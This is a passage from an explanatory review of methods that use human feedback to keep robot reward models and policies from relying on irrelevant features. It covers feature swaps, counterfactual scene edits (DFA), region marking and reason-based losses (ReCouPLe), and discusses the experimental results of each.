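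Some preferences don't break down into features. Peng and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers a football to a basketball but has no separate opinion on bounciness, colour or size. Even when swaps work perfectly, they only have the same effect as deleting a distractor, and in Tien and colleagues' experiments, deletion did not stop the feeding robot from pushing the spoon past the person's mouth.

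### Irrelevant here or irrelevant everywhere?

A feature that didn't matter in one comparison may matter in another. Someone who chooses a green mushroom with a neutral smell over a red one with a pleasant smell may mention only colour, but still refuse a stinky mushroom.

Peng and colleagues describe two ways to create the new examples. If the feature is irrelevant in general, the algorithm can give it any possible value, including values the person did not see. If the feature is irrelevant only in this comparison, the algorithm should only swap the values the person saw between the two options. With five irrelevant features that have three values each, the first method allows 59,049 versions of one comparison and the second allows at most 32. They chose the second method because it is more cautious, and left comparing the two methods for later work.

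The benefit of this caution depends on how the reward represents the feature. If each smell has its own score, swapping neutral and pleasant makes those two scores equal but doesn't constrain the score for stinky. If smell is a single number multiplied by one weight, the same swap pushes that weight to zero, so the learner ignores stinky smells too.

People sometimes signal how widely they mean a statement to apply. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) studied this with the mushroom task that Peng and colleagues later adapted. Ninety-nine participants advised tourists who would visit one mushroom patch that the participant could see and up to three more that the participant couldn't. Participants favoured instructions, such as which mushroom to take, when the tourist would visit only the visible patch, and descriptions of a feature's value when the tourist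 would visit other patches too.

A listener can use this pattern to infer the intended scope. In simulations with the participants' statements, a listener that did so earned an average reward of 0.94 on new patches, compared with 0.83 and 0.91 for listeners that assumed a fixed scope and 0.79 for one that took the statements literally. The participants were saying what was valuable, and Sumers and colleagues did not test whether people signal the scope of irrelevance in the same way.

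Another option is to learn when a feature matters. Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Reliability*, give the example of a car in the next lane. Its speed is usually a poor guide for the driver, since it may be slowing down to turn, but at a pedestrian crossing it may be braking for someone the driver can't see. Their method trains one model on human annotations to predict which features matter in each situation. It then trains a second model while deleting or randomising the features that the first predicts are irrelevant in that situation.

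Ghosal and colleagues tested this on the MountainCar task. The previous action was a distractor in de Haan and colleagues' study of that task, but Ghosal and colleagues made it useful in part of the track by adding noise to the car's velocity there. With annotations on 10% of the training data, their policy scored −139.5, compared with −170.4 for a policy that never saw the previous action and −194 for one that always did. The annotations came from the experimenters' definition of the task.

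In a test on recorded traffic, human annotators had marked which other road users mattered to a self-driving car. When the researchers removed the irrelevant ones from the test scenes, the average error in predicting the car's path was 0.774 with the method and 0.817 with ordinary training. Deleting road users at random during training gave an error of 0.815, so the annotators' labels provided nearly all of the benefit. Both experiments trained models to predict actions or movements, not rewards.

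Rewards can also depend on context. In *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025), the distance between a robot arm and a stove matters only when the stove is hot. The robot shows a person two situations and asks in which one it better respects the stove distance. If the person answers "equal", the robot learns that the distance is irrelevant in both. In simulation, this method improved reward accuracy by up to 15% when the learner had only 5 to 10 ordinary preferences for the new task.

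In the simulations, the learned feature still had some influence when the stove was off or the cup was empty, though it should have been irrelevant. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to random sampling, which can leave parts of the range uncovered. They did not see this failure in a study where 12 people taught two features with a few fixed contexts each. The participants disagreed about what effect context should have. For the distance between a utensil and a person, six shared one general pattern and the other six described five variations.

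### Mushrooms, flights and 36 people

Peng and colleagues tested their method first with simulated people who answered every question perfectly. The mushrooms had six features (texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell) with three values each. The true reward depended on one feature (17%), three features (50%) or all six (100%). Four learners received different information:

- which mushroom was better
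- the same, plus preferences on single features
- which mushroom was better, plus the relevant features, which allowed swaps
- all of this information together

Each learned reward was scored by the probability it gave to the truly best options. The learner with all the information needed the fewest comparisons to learn an accurate reward, and the learner with only plain comparisons did worst. The advantage was greatest when few features mattered.

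The number of possible swaps helps explain this. If the three values are equally likely, two random mushrooms differ on any given feature two-thirds of the time. One comparison then yields an average of about 12 new comparisons when one feature is relevant, 3.6 when three are, and none when all six are. Peng and colleagues nevertheless report that swaps helped with all three kinds of reward. It is unclear why they helped when all six features were relevant, because the algorithm has nothing to swap if the person mentions every feature.

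The second task used real descriptions of flight preferences, which Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) had collected for *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*. Their participants saw three flights and described in their own words the best one under a reward function that the researchers supplied. Peng and colleagues turned each set of three flights into two comparisons and sampled 20 reward functions with their descriptions. They gave each description to the language model GPT-4, which marked each of eight features as relevant or irrelevant. The full method again needed fewer examples than plain comparisons did to learn an accurate reward.

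One participant wrote "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops", which leaves arrival time, price and airline as irrelevant. Each of the four airlines is a separate feature, so two flights on different airlines can differ on four irrelevant features. Swapping these between the flights, alone or in combination, gives up to 15 new comparisons. Eight of these swap only one of the two airline features, leaving one flight with no airline and the other with two. A weighted sum can still learn from these impossible flights, but a more flexible model might learn something odd from them.

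In the final test, 36 people recruited online, in three groups of 12, each answered 30 queries about mushrooms. One group only compared mushrooms, another also compared them feature by feature, and the third also described which features mattered. The rewards learned from each group's answers ranked in the same order as in the simulations, especially when few features mattered.

The table shows how the extra questions affected people, compared with the group that only compared mushrooms.

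| Measure | Feature by feature | Feature by feature, plus a description |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of describing preferences | Higher (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.43) |
| Frustration | Higher (p = 0.01) | No significant difference (p = 0.19) |
| Time taken | Longer (p = 0.03) | No significant difference (p = 0.41) |

Surprisingly, people who answered more kinds of question reported less trouble. Peng and colleagues suggest that describing the important features is more natural than judging every feature. But each group had only 12 people, so a real difference in effort could easily have gone undetected.

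Participants in this study learned to read a reward function and calculate each mushroom's tastiness from it, rather than expressing their own tastes, so they knew exactly which features mattered. Explaining a real preference may be harder.

All these tasks are linear contextual bandits, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features and each choice has no effect on later ones. In the robot tasks where reward misidentification appeared, a policy optimised the learned reward over a sequence of steps, but that did not happen here. Peng and colleagues also did not introduce a spurious correlation in training and then remove it. The experiments therefore show that swaps speed up learning, but the case for robustness depends on the symmetry argument.

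### Explaining what was wrong with a trajectory

Explanations can also turn one complaint about an agent's behaviour into many. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) starts with a developer's reward function, which may leave something out. Its method, ITERS, repeats four steps.

1. Train the agent for a while, then show the user its highest-scoring trajectories.
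2. Let the user mark a bad stretch and explain what was wrong. The explanation can name a feature, point to the actions or state a rule, such as "more than five orders in a week".
3. Generate 10,000 similar stretches that keep whatever the explanation mentions and randomise the rest.
4. Train a network to predict how often the user has marked such behaviour, and use its output as a penalty in the next round of training.

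The idea extends a method in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020) for feedback on single decisions. In that method, people draw boxes around the parts of an image that matter, then the algorithm blurs the rest in different ways and keeps the feedback unchanged.

ITERS interprets irrelevance more broadly than Peng and colleagues do, since it replaces unmentioned features with random values instead of values from the same comparison. This can randomise features that matter. In a highway simulation, the user objects to frequent lane changes, and the explanation names only the car's sideways position. ITERS therefore randomises the positions of the other cars in the generated examples, so the penalty applies equally to a needless lane change and to one that avoids a crash.

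Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS with simulated users on three tasks. The table gives the number of stretches these users marked at the best penalty strength, averaged over three runs.

| Task | What the original reward left out | Marked stretches |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal on a grid | A cost for turning, so the agent turned on the spot forever | 3 |
| Driving on a highway | A cost for changing lanes | 123.3 |
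| Managing a shop's stock | The cost of deliveries | 4.3 |

With a suitable penalty strength, the agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. For the highway, the comparison covered only the number of lane changes. A penalty that was too weak had little effect, and on the grid the strongest one slowed learning, perhaps because it also discouraged good actions. The highway needed far more feedback because the same fault can appear in many forms. Gajcin and colleagues did not run ITERS without explanations, so it is unclear how much the generated examples contributed.

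### Swaps, noise and edited scenes in longer tasks

Later work has applied similar ideas to tasks with many steps, usually with less human input. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) swaps the values of irrelevant variables between recorded steps from different trajectories. It swaps each variable's values from before and after the step together, which preserves how the variable changed. Across 39 simulated tasks, the full method, which also steers exploration towards influential actions, generally learned faster than earlier methods.

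In this method, an algorithm rather than a person identifies what is irrelevant, using recorded states and rewards. A learner that has only preferences lacks this data. Even with recorded rewards, the method could not settle the two-box problem, where size and colour always go together.

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, take the information from spoken or written instructions. A robot arm carries a mug near a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe each state. A language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks the numbers that matter. The learner fits a reward to demonstrations, with an added penalty of

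|r(state with noise in one irrelevant number) − r(state)|

for each irrelevant number. This compares a state directly with its altered copy, so it also catches the faulty neural network in the box example, which swaps alone missed.

The penalty discourages the learner from using numbers marked irrelevant, but the learner can still recover a relevant number that the language model wrongly left out. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero would be simpler, but then the learner could never recover it. In simulation, compared with learners trained with the penalty, learners that zeroed the numbers needed up to 33% more demonstrations for similar accuracy, and learners without masks needed up to 4.7 times as many.

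With clear instructions, the language model kept every relevant number, but 21% of the numbers it kept were irrelevant. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", it missed 9% of the relevant numbers, and 47% of the numbers it kept were irrelevant. Having a language model first clarify the vague instruction by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path reduced the irrelevant share to 30%, but raised the share of relevant numbers missed to 12%.

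The researchers then collected 1,200 demonstrations from two experts who guided a physical arm. They used each learned reward to pick the best of a set of recorded trajectories. Compared with using no masks, masks from the language model reduced the loss in true reward by 44.8%, and perfect masks reduced it by 59.4%. Choosing from recorded trajectories is a weaker test than training a policy, which could reach states that no demonstration contains.

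Swaps teach a learner which features to ignore, but an edit can also change a feature that matters. In *PRIMT* (2025), a language model alters one important step in a preferred trajectory, for example by adding a short hesitation before the robot grasps a cube. The edited trajectory serves as a slightly worse alternative, which helps the learner attribute the preference to that step.

A person can make the edit directly. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a robot that should keep away from a laptop with a cup beside it. Pulling the arm away from the laptop also pulls it away from the cup, so the correction doesn't show which object matters. In the paper's method, the person keeps the arm's motion fixed and moves the laptop until the motion is acceptable. The cup stays where it was, so only the laptop can explain why the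 motion became acceptable.

The test placed the laptop somewhere new, which broke the link between the two objects. After corrections to the arm, every model still treated the area around the original positions as the one to avoid. After edits to the scene, a model that received the arm's position relative to each object learned nearly the right feature. Two more flexible networks marked too large an area, and an earlier method failed to connect the feature with the laptop.

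Ngui and colleagues also taught the models that the laptop matters only when the robot carries an open cup. They added examples with a closed cup and trained the models to give every moment in those examples the same value. The two flexible networks came close to zero error for the closed cup, so they learned when a feature is irrelevant better than the simpler model did. The researchers made all the corrections and edits themselves and have not yet studied which edits other people would choose.

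## How can people find the irrelevant concept behind a robot's failure?

Ngui and colleagues already knew that the laptop was the relevant object when they moved it to correct a robot, but someone whose robot has just failed may not know which part of the scene caused the failure. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* describes a method, DFA, that searches for the concept that caused the failure and then asks the person whether that concept should matter. DFA repairs a policy and doesn't fit a reward model, so its results are evidence about using irrelevance flags in imitation, not in learned rewards.

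### The glass mug

Suppose a factory trains a robot to fetch ceramic and metal mugs. Its new owner asks for a glass mug, and the robot crashes into the coffee table. The robot failed because the mug was glass, but the owner might blame the table or the mug's position. DFA handles the failure in five steps.

1. The robot attempts the task, and the owner says whether it succeeded.
2. If it failed, the owner demonstrates the task once in the same scene.
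3. The system edits concepts in the scene, such as the mug's material or colour, and runs the unchanged policy in each edited version. It looks for the smallest edit that makes the policy act as the owner did.
4. The owner watches the failed run and the successful one, and says whether the edited concept is irrelevant to the task.
5. If it is irrelevant, the system copies the owner's demonstration across every value of that concept, keeps the actions the same, and fine-tunes the policy on the result.

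The successful run in the edited scene is the counterfactual demonstration. To find it, the system solves

minimise Σᵢⱼ 1[Φ(s)ᵢⱼ ≠ Φ(s′)ᵢⱼ], subject to |a′ₜ − aₜ| < ε at every step t.

Here s is the original starting scene and s′ the edited one. Φ turns a scene into a list of concepts, where entry ij is the value of concept j (such as colour) for object i, so the sum counts the edits. The owner's action at step t is aₜ, the policy's action in the edited scene is a′ₜ, and ε is the largest difference that still counts as a match.

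This example shows how the search would choose between four versions of the mug scene.

| Edit to a blue glass mug | Number of edits | What the policy does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Crashes | No match |
| Blue becomes white | 1 | Crashes | No match |
| Glass becomes ceramic | 1 | Fetches the mug | Smallest match |
| Both | 2 | Fetches the mug | Match, but larger than necessary |

The search shows which concepts the policy depends on, but only the owner can say whether it should depend on them. Suppose a robot fails to reach a yellow goal because it never saw yellow in training, and the search finds that it would have reached a red one. If the instruction was "go to any goal", colour is irrelevant, and it helps to train the robot on copies of the demonstration with different goal colours. But those copies would teach the robot to ignore the instruction if it was "go to the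 yellow goal". When the owner says that the concept matters, the system fine-tunes only on the original demonstration.

If a person answers that colour is irrelevant, one demonstration can become up to 81 in the largest test environment, where colour has 81 values. As with swap augmentation, a mistaken answer affects every copy.

Using the copies also assumes that the same actions remain correct. An owner may be happy with any mug, but a tall mug needs a higher grasp than a short one. The robot must then adjust its movement to the mug's shape even though the owner doesn't care about it, and a yes-or-no question about the owner's goal may not reveal this.

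### Five people without help

The researchers first checked whether people need the search. They used VIMA, a simulated environment in which a robot arm picks up one object and places it on another. Five people each saw five tasks and tried to select the concepts that mattered, without counterfactual demonstrations. None did better than chance.

Two of them selected too many concepts. For "pick up the flower and put it on the pan", only the shapes of the two objects mattered, but they added the colours because they weren't sure how the concepts affected the robot. The other three selected too few. For "put it on the blue pan", they chose the goal's colour but overlooked its shape, because the goal they saw was a pan and they didn't imagine it being anything else.

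Five people are too few to estimate how often each mistake happens, but the second mistake is easy to understand, because people have little reason to mention a property they have never seen vary. Peng, Bobu and colleagues similarly observe in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* that it may be infeasible for users to put everything that matters to them into words. A counterfactual demonstration removes the need for a full list by showing one variation that affects the policy.

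### Twenty people with counterfactuals

The main study had 20 participants, of whom only 10% had worked with machine learning. Each faced 12 tasks, for a total of 240 responses. The tasks came from VIMA and two simpler simulations. In one, an agent moves across a plane to a coloured goal, and in the other it picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal.

The failures came from a changed object, a new distractor, or something outside the list of concepts, such as a changed location. Participants watched the failed run and named the concept they thought was responsible. For a changed object, they had to name both the object and the right property, and for a new distractor, all of its visual properties.

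In all three environments, participants were significantly more accurate with counterfactual demonstrations than with the failed run alone (p < 0.001 in each). The improvement was largest in VIMA, which has 29 shapes and 81 colours to choose from.

The paper calls the study between-subject, which would mean that different people saw each condition, but it describes participants answering first from the failed run and again after seeing the counterfactual. If the same people answered twice, some of the improvement could come from having a second try.

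A counterfactual also lets people diagnose the failure by spotting the difference between two scenes. This helps them understand the robot, but the system made the edit, so DFA needs people only to judge whether the changed concept is relevant.

The study also measured this judgement, using tasks where the edited concept mattered to the goal. In one example, the instruction was to go to the blue object, but the counterfactual showed the robot reaching a red one. Participants correctly rejected these counterfactuals 79% of the time. Their answers differed significantly from those on matching tasks with broader goals (p < 0.001), so they weren't simply approving every proposal.

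The other 21% of the time, participants did not reject an invariance that conflicted with the goal. In a deployed system, accepting such an invariance would lead to a full set of misleading demonstrations. The researchers assigned the goals, so the figure measures how well people apply a goal they have just read, and it might be higher or lower for their own preferences.

### How much the feedback improved the policy

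To find out whether better answers produce better policies, the researchers compared four ways of choosing which concepts to vary in the demonstration.

| Condition | Concepts varied |
|---|---|
| Random | All possible concepts, at random, with no human feedback |
| Failed run only | The correct concept as often as people identified it from the failed run, otherwise a random one |
| Counterfactual | The correct concept as often as people identified it with a counterfactual, otherwise a random one |
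| Oracle | Always the correct concept |

The researchers tested each fine-tuned policy on 10 new tasks with the same goal. More accurate feedback made fine-tuning more efficient, so people who had seen counterfactuals gave more useful guidance than those who had seen only the failed run.

The two human conditions were simulations based on accuracy rates, and nobody fine-tuned a policy on an individual participant's answers. If varying the correct concept works better than varying a random one, the condition with the higher accuracy rate will almost automatically do better. Suppose the policy succeeds 90% of the time after the correct concept is varied and 40% after a random one is. People who are right half the time would then produce an average success rate of 65%, and people who are right 80% of the time would produce 80%.

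This comparison also included only failures in which the changed concept was irrelevant, so it measured the benefit of correct flags but not the harm from wrongly approved ones.

### A known vocabulary, an editor and a perfect teacher

DFA can only identify a concept as the cause of a failure if the concept is on its list. Andi Peng, who led the project, said in ASME's *How to Talk Robot* that most objects have shape, size and colour, and that the system extracts these from the scene. If glare from a window caused the failure, the search might find nothing, or it might find an edit that happens to help, such as replacing shiny glass with dull ceramic, in which case the owner would be asked about the wrong concept. Even when the list includes the right concept, several edits of the same size can fix the failure, which is one reason to have the owner check the result.

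The search tries every value of every concept, using privileged information about the order of the objects. With four objects in VIMA, there are 432 ways to change one shape or colour and about 79,000 ways to change two. Testing each change requires a run of the policy. The researchers reduced the work by first checking whether an object's presence affected the behaviour.

Newer methods avoid the search by making the decision easier to inspect. *ConceptTree* (2026) uses a decision tree over named concepts to predict which skill a robot will choose. When the prediction is wrong, the method finds the split where the tree's path diverges from the nearest path to the correct skill. It then changes only the concept tested at that split and recalculates the prediction. This takes one edit instead of thousands, but it needs a tree whose concepts describe the decision well.

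*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) examines the policy's internal features instead of editing the scene. A monitor calculates a failure score as a weighted sum of these features. Each feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by its distance from its average in successful runs, and a concept's contribution is the sum of the contributions of the features linked to it. In one failure, the policy decided to close the gripper before it represented the bowl as within reach. A language model summarizes such findings in a short note, with instructions to mention only concepts on the monitor's list.

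These contributions show exactly how the monitor's score divides among the features, but a feature that predicts failure doesn't necessarily cause it. DFA's edits provide stronger evidence of cause because they show that the policy behaves differently when the concept changes. The note also doesn't show whether the user wants the concept to matter.

Editing a scene is easy in a simulator, where colour and shape are settings. It is harder with camera images, though image generators have made it more practical. *ReShoot* (2026) generates new versions of recorded demonstrations while keeping the robot's motion and the recorded actions. *Augmentron* (Tandon, Doriwala and Choghari, 2026) changes the surroundings and the work surface consistently across several cameras and over time. On three physical tasks, replacing half of the real training data with such edits improved success with unfamiliar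 distractors and workspaces.

Tools like these could produce the copies for DFA's last step, but its search also needs images that show what happens when the policy acts differently in the edited scene. A repainted recording can't show this, so a physical robot would need a simulator of its surroundings, or the owner would have to change the scene by hand.

Finally, an oracle demonstrator supplied the correct behaviour in the user study. Real people are less consistent, which matters because DFA compares actions at every step. If the owner reaches for the mug from the left and the policy would have reached from the right, both succeed but their actions don't match, so the search could reject the correct edit. The paper notes that comparing whole trajectories could replace the step-by-step measure. All the experiments were in simulation, and ASME reported that the next step was a physical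 robot.

### Marking relevant regions instead

People can also point out what matters before anything has gone wrong. In EXPAND, the method from *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, people judge whether an agent's action was good or bad and draw boxes around what matters. The method blurs everything outside these boxes.

EXPAND uses the blurred images twice. Besides reusing the person's judgement for them, it penalises the agent if its estimates change. If Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the future reward from taking action a in image s, and f(s) is a blurred copy, the penalty is the average of

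|Q(s, a) − Q(f(s), a)|

over all actions and blurred copies. Each of the two uses improved learning, and the combination worked best.

A program generated the feedback in the main experiments, which covered a simple taxi game and four Atari games. In the taxi game and Pong, EXPAND learned a near-optimal policy with 35% fewer samples than methods that used only good and bad labels. In Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than the same agent without boxes. Blurring or cropping whole images didn't help and sometimes made learning worse, so the gain depended on knowing which regions to leave unchanged.

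The researchers also tested human trainers on the driving game Enduro, with up to 30 minutes of interaction per run. Trainers provided an average of 2,026 judgements with boxes and 2,405 without them. The boxes took little effort because software detected and tracked the cars and lanes, so trainers only had to deselect the irrelevant ones. Agents trained with boxes did significantly better for the same amount of human time, although each method had only three runs.

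These experiments measured how quickly the agents learned. The agents received the game's own reward throughout, and no test broke a correlation that held during training. EXPAND therefore provides evidence that marking relevant regions saves effort, but little evidence about robustness or learned rewards.

*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) addresses causal confusion more directly. If a bowl always stands beside the cup in the demonstrations, a robot can learn to reach for a spot next to the bowl. As with size and colour in the two-box example, the demonstrations don't show which object matters, so the robot reaches for the wrong place once the bowl moves.

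In one approach, people attach small printed markers to the relevant objects and mention them aloud while demonstrating the task. The system blacks out the rest of the image and trains the policy on what remains. It then trains a second network to extract the same features from the full image, so the robot doesn't need markers or speech when it works alone. In a coffee-making task, people attached the markers in less than 15 seconds.

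In a simulated test, the robot had to pick up a red block that was always on the left or right of the table in the demonstrations. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded when the block was in the centre, while every alternative succeeded less than 20% of the time. The gap was smaller when the block was on the left or right, where CIVIL succeeded over 80% of the time and the alternatives over 50%. However, CIVIL also trained on extra scenes with randomly placed objects and labelled block positions, which probably included the centre, so the human annotations were not the only source of this robustness.

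*RoboAug* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines human-drawn boxes with generated images on physical robots. A person draws boxes around the relevant objects in one image per task. Software then finds and tracks the same objects in the other recordings. An image generator replaces the background but leaves the objects and the robot unchanged. An additional training loss encourages the policy to represent each relevant object the same way across images.

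For each task, they added 250 generated trajectories to 50 real ones and tested the policies with new backgrounds, new lighting and distractor objects all at once. GenAug, the best of the earlier methods they tested, also generates new backgrounds. The table gives each robot's average success over five tasks.

| Robot | No augmentation | GenAug | RoboAug |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR-5e | 9% | 31% | 47% |
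| AgileX | 16% | 34% | 60% |
| Tian Gong 2.0 | 19% | 42% | 67% |

The human boxes matter because automatic detectors often miss objects in robot images. If the generator paints over an object, the policy can learn to grasp at empty space. On two of the tasks, perfect outlines of the objects would have raised success from 68% to 75%, so tracking errors still lowered success. The extra training loss also helped, raising success on three tasks from 46% to 56%.

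These experiments tested robustness to distribution shift on real hardware, which the DFA study did not. But a box, like a gaze map, can't single out one property of an object. RoboAug preserves the pixels of each boxed object, so its edits can't teach a robot that a mug's colour or material is irrelevant. DFA can express that distinction because its user approves an invariance to one property of one object.

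In much other work on robustness, designers choose the invariances. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), for example, trains policies to ignore changes in camera angle, lighting and clutter. These are safe choices for most tasks, but a designer can't know in advance whether a particular owner cares about the colour of a mug.

### What a reward model would need

A version of DFA for rewards would have to compare scores instead of actions. It could look for the smallest edit that makes the reward model's ranking match a person's preference. Suppose the model adds 0.5 for a large box and 1.5 for a red one. It scores a small red box at 1.5 and a large blue one at 0.5, although the person prefers the large one. Painting the large box red raises its score to 2.0 and corrects the ranking, but changing the size of either box does not. The system would then ask the person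 whether colour should matter. If the person says no, it could retrain the reward model using swap augmentation.

The system would also need to find pairs that the reward ranks wrongly. The search would have to include trajectories from a policy trained on the learned reward, because optimisation can expose errors that do not show up in the training data. Repainting the scene would also never reveal distractors that are properties of the motion, such as joint speed in Reacher.

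*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) describes a system that changes the motion. It takes part of a trajectory, generates an alternative that starts in the same state but follows different actions, and shows the average learned reward of each. If a car scores 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a user can guess that the reward penalises swerving. Among other criteria, the system looks for pairs of short, similar trajectories with very different rewards.

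They tested the explanations on a neural network that stood in for a person, in a grid world where an agent rescues people from a fire. Training on the explanations brought the network's predictions closer to the learned reward on new trajectories, but the predictions were still imperfect. The method covers only diagnosis, with no step where a person says whether the difference it reveals should affect the reward. Two trajectories with different actions also usually differ in several features at once, so a person's answer would be harder to turn into an irrelevance flag than an answer about one edited mug.

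## How can a stated reason constrain what the reward model learns?

An edited scene can isolate one concept, but two complete movements usually differ in several ways. A person comparing them can still say why one is better. The learner then has to make its reward depend on that reason, which is a sentence, while the reward model's inputs are numbers or pixels.

### From a remark to a moment in the trajectory

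*PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) describes an early method of this kind. After choosing between two videos of a robot, a person can type a reason. GPT-4 matches the text to features on the designers' list and labels each match by whether the person liked it and whether its value was high or low. For "moved at a slower pace", it might label low speed as good. The algorithm then finds the slowest stretch of the preferred video and trains the reward to be higher there, in addition to fitting the choice itself.

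Forty people tested the method online, each answering 20 comparisons of a robot that had to reach a star without disturbing three pedestrians. Half of the participants could also give reasons. The robot trained with reasons reached a reward of just above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the one trained on choices alone. When people had a preference, they typed a reason 61% of the time. GPT-4 identified the features correctly in 86% of cases, judged against a human reader, and in about 12% of cases it named a feature the person had not mentioned.

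Holk and colleagues present the method as a remedy for causal confusion, but they measured learning speed and final reward and didn't test what happens when a correlation from training is broken. The method also has a weakness similar to that of gaze, because it turns a reason into a stretch of time. If the reason picks out the slowest stretch, for example, anything else that happens then, including a distractor, also earns extra reward.

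### Splitting a trajectory along the reason

ReCouPLe, which Hwang and colleagues designed for the problem of the red and blue boxes, does not need a list of features. A pretrained language model with fixed weights turns the task description ("pick up the larger cube") into a vector θ and the reason ("the cube is larger") into a vector ψ. A trainable neural network turns each trajectory into a vector φ of the same length, and the reward is the dot product φ·θ.

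ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that lies along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

Taking the dot product of each part with θ splits the reward in the same way, into r∥ and r⊥. The aim is for r∥ alone to explain the preference.

A two-dimensional example shows what this adds. Let ψ be (1, 0) and θ be (0.8, 0.6), and let a and b be the preferred trajectory's leads in r∥ and r⊥. The three networks below all give the preferred trajectory a total lead of 2, so they all have the same ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, 0.127.

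| Difference between the two trajectories' vectors | a | b | Loss using r∥ only | b² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.50, 0): all along the reason | 2 | 0 | 0.127 | 0 |
| (1.25, 1.67): mixed | 1 | 1 | 0.313 | 1 |
| (0, 3.33): all at right angles | 0 | 2 | 0.693 | 4 |

The fourth column shows the reason loss, a Bradley-Terry loss that uses only r∥. It penalises the network when this reason-aligned part does not predict the choice. But it doesn't stop r⊥ from also predicting the choice, so ReCouPLe adds a consistency loss, which comes in two versions.

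ReCouPLe-EC, the equality version, adds b², the last column of the table. This pushes both trajectories towards the same r⊥, so that only the stated reason can account for the preference between them. It suits pairs that differ only in what is mentioned in the reason.

ReCouPLe-IC, the inequality version, is for comparisons in which other differences may matter too. With σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), it adds

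−ln σ(a − b) − ln σ(a + b).

The first term falls as the lead in r∥ grows relative to the lead in r⊥. On its own, it would keep falling as b became more negative, with r⊥ giving the rejected trajectory a higher reward than the preferred one. The second term, the ordinary loss on the total reward, prevents this.

The sum has the same form as the swap-augmentation loss in Peng and colleagues' method. If two trajectories exchange their φ⊥ parts, the preferred one's lead changes from a + b to a − b, so ReCouPLe-IC in effect trains on a swapped pair without building a new scene. For any given a, the loss is lowest at b = 0, but it rises slowly as b moves away from zero. Before weighting, a lead of 1 in r⊥ adds 1 to the loss under the equality version. Under the inequality version, it adds 0.11 when a is 2 and only 0.02 when a is 4.

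The last component, the ratio regulariser, adds a penalty when r∥ makes up more than a fraction α of a trajectory's reward:

max(0, |r∥| / (|r∥| + |r⊥| + ε) − α),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Its purpose is to stop the whole reward from collapsing onto the reason. The regulariser is compatible with the equality version because it looks at the reward of each trajectory, not at the difference between them. Two trajectories could each earn 3 in r⊥ for moving a cube to the target, while values of 2.5 and 0.5 in r∥ separate the one that moved the larger cube from the one that moved the smaller.

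### A reason needs more than one task

None of these losses ties ψ to size. "The cube is larger" is just a fixed vector for the trajectory network. If every comparison showed a large red cube beating a small blue one for the same stated reason, the network could represent redness along ψ and still satisfy all the losses. ReCouPLe would therefore not solve the original two-box problem from that data alone.

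In their tests, Hwang and colleagues always combined tasks with opposite colours. The larger cube was red in the Pick and Pull tasks and blue in Place and Push, and all of these tasks came with the same reason. Representing redness along ψ would explain the choices in Pick but contradict those in Place, whereas size explains both. A learner without reasons can more easily form a separate colour rule for each task, because each task has its own θ. The task descriptions also mentioned the larger cube, but the learners without reasons still relied on colour.

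The reason thus works largely as a label showing that choices in different tasks have the same cause. The evidence against colour still comes from varied data. For single tasks, Hwang and colleagues report only the plain method, so their results don't show what a reason adds when colour and size always vary together.

### Swapping the colours

In each simulated scene, a robot arm had to move the larger of two cubes. Programs produced trajectories that moved one cube or the other, and the label always favoured moving the larger. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours and measured how often the learned reward ranked a pair correctly. A reward that depends only on colour would score 0 on this test, one that depends only on size would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5.

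They compared ReCouPLe with plain preference learning and with a simpler method of using reasons, adapted from Peng and colleagues' pragmatic feature preferences. The simpler method adds an auxiliary loss that makes the preferred trajectory score higher on φ·ψ. In an earlier workshop paper on ReCouPLe, *Causally Robust Preference Learning with Reasons*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues point out that this loss doesn't keep other information out of the reward. The reason tags of Nayak and colleagues don't keep it out either.

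The table shows accuracy on Pick after the swap, averaged over three runs. The state-based tests used each cube's colour, size and position as inputs, with 1,000 comparisons per task. The image-based tests used camera images, with 500 comparisons per task.

| Method | State, two tasks | State, four tasks | Images, two tasks | Images, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, trained on Pick only | 0.540 | 0.540 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
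| Plain, trained on all tasks | 0.600 | 0.707 | 0.167 | 0.533 |
| Reason as auxiliary loss | 0.620 | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.807 |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 0.633 | 0.600 | 0.433 | 0.960 |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 0.820 | 0.773 | 0.707 | 0.960 |

With the original colours, every method scored at least 0.94 on Pick from state inputs and at least 0.83 from images. After the colour swap, the plain reward trained on images chose the wrong cube five times out of six, so it had mostly learned colour. ReCouPLe-EC did much better with both kinds of input. With images, going from two tasks to four helped every method that could use the extra tasks, which fits the idea that much of the evidence against colour comes from comparing tasks.

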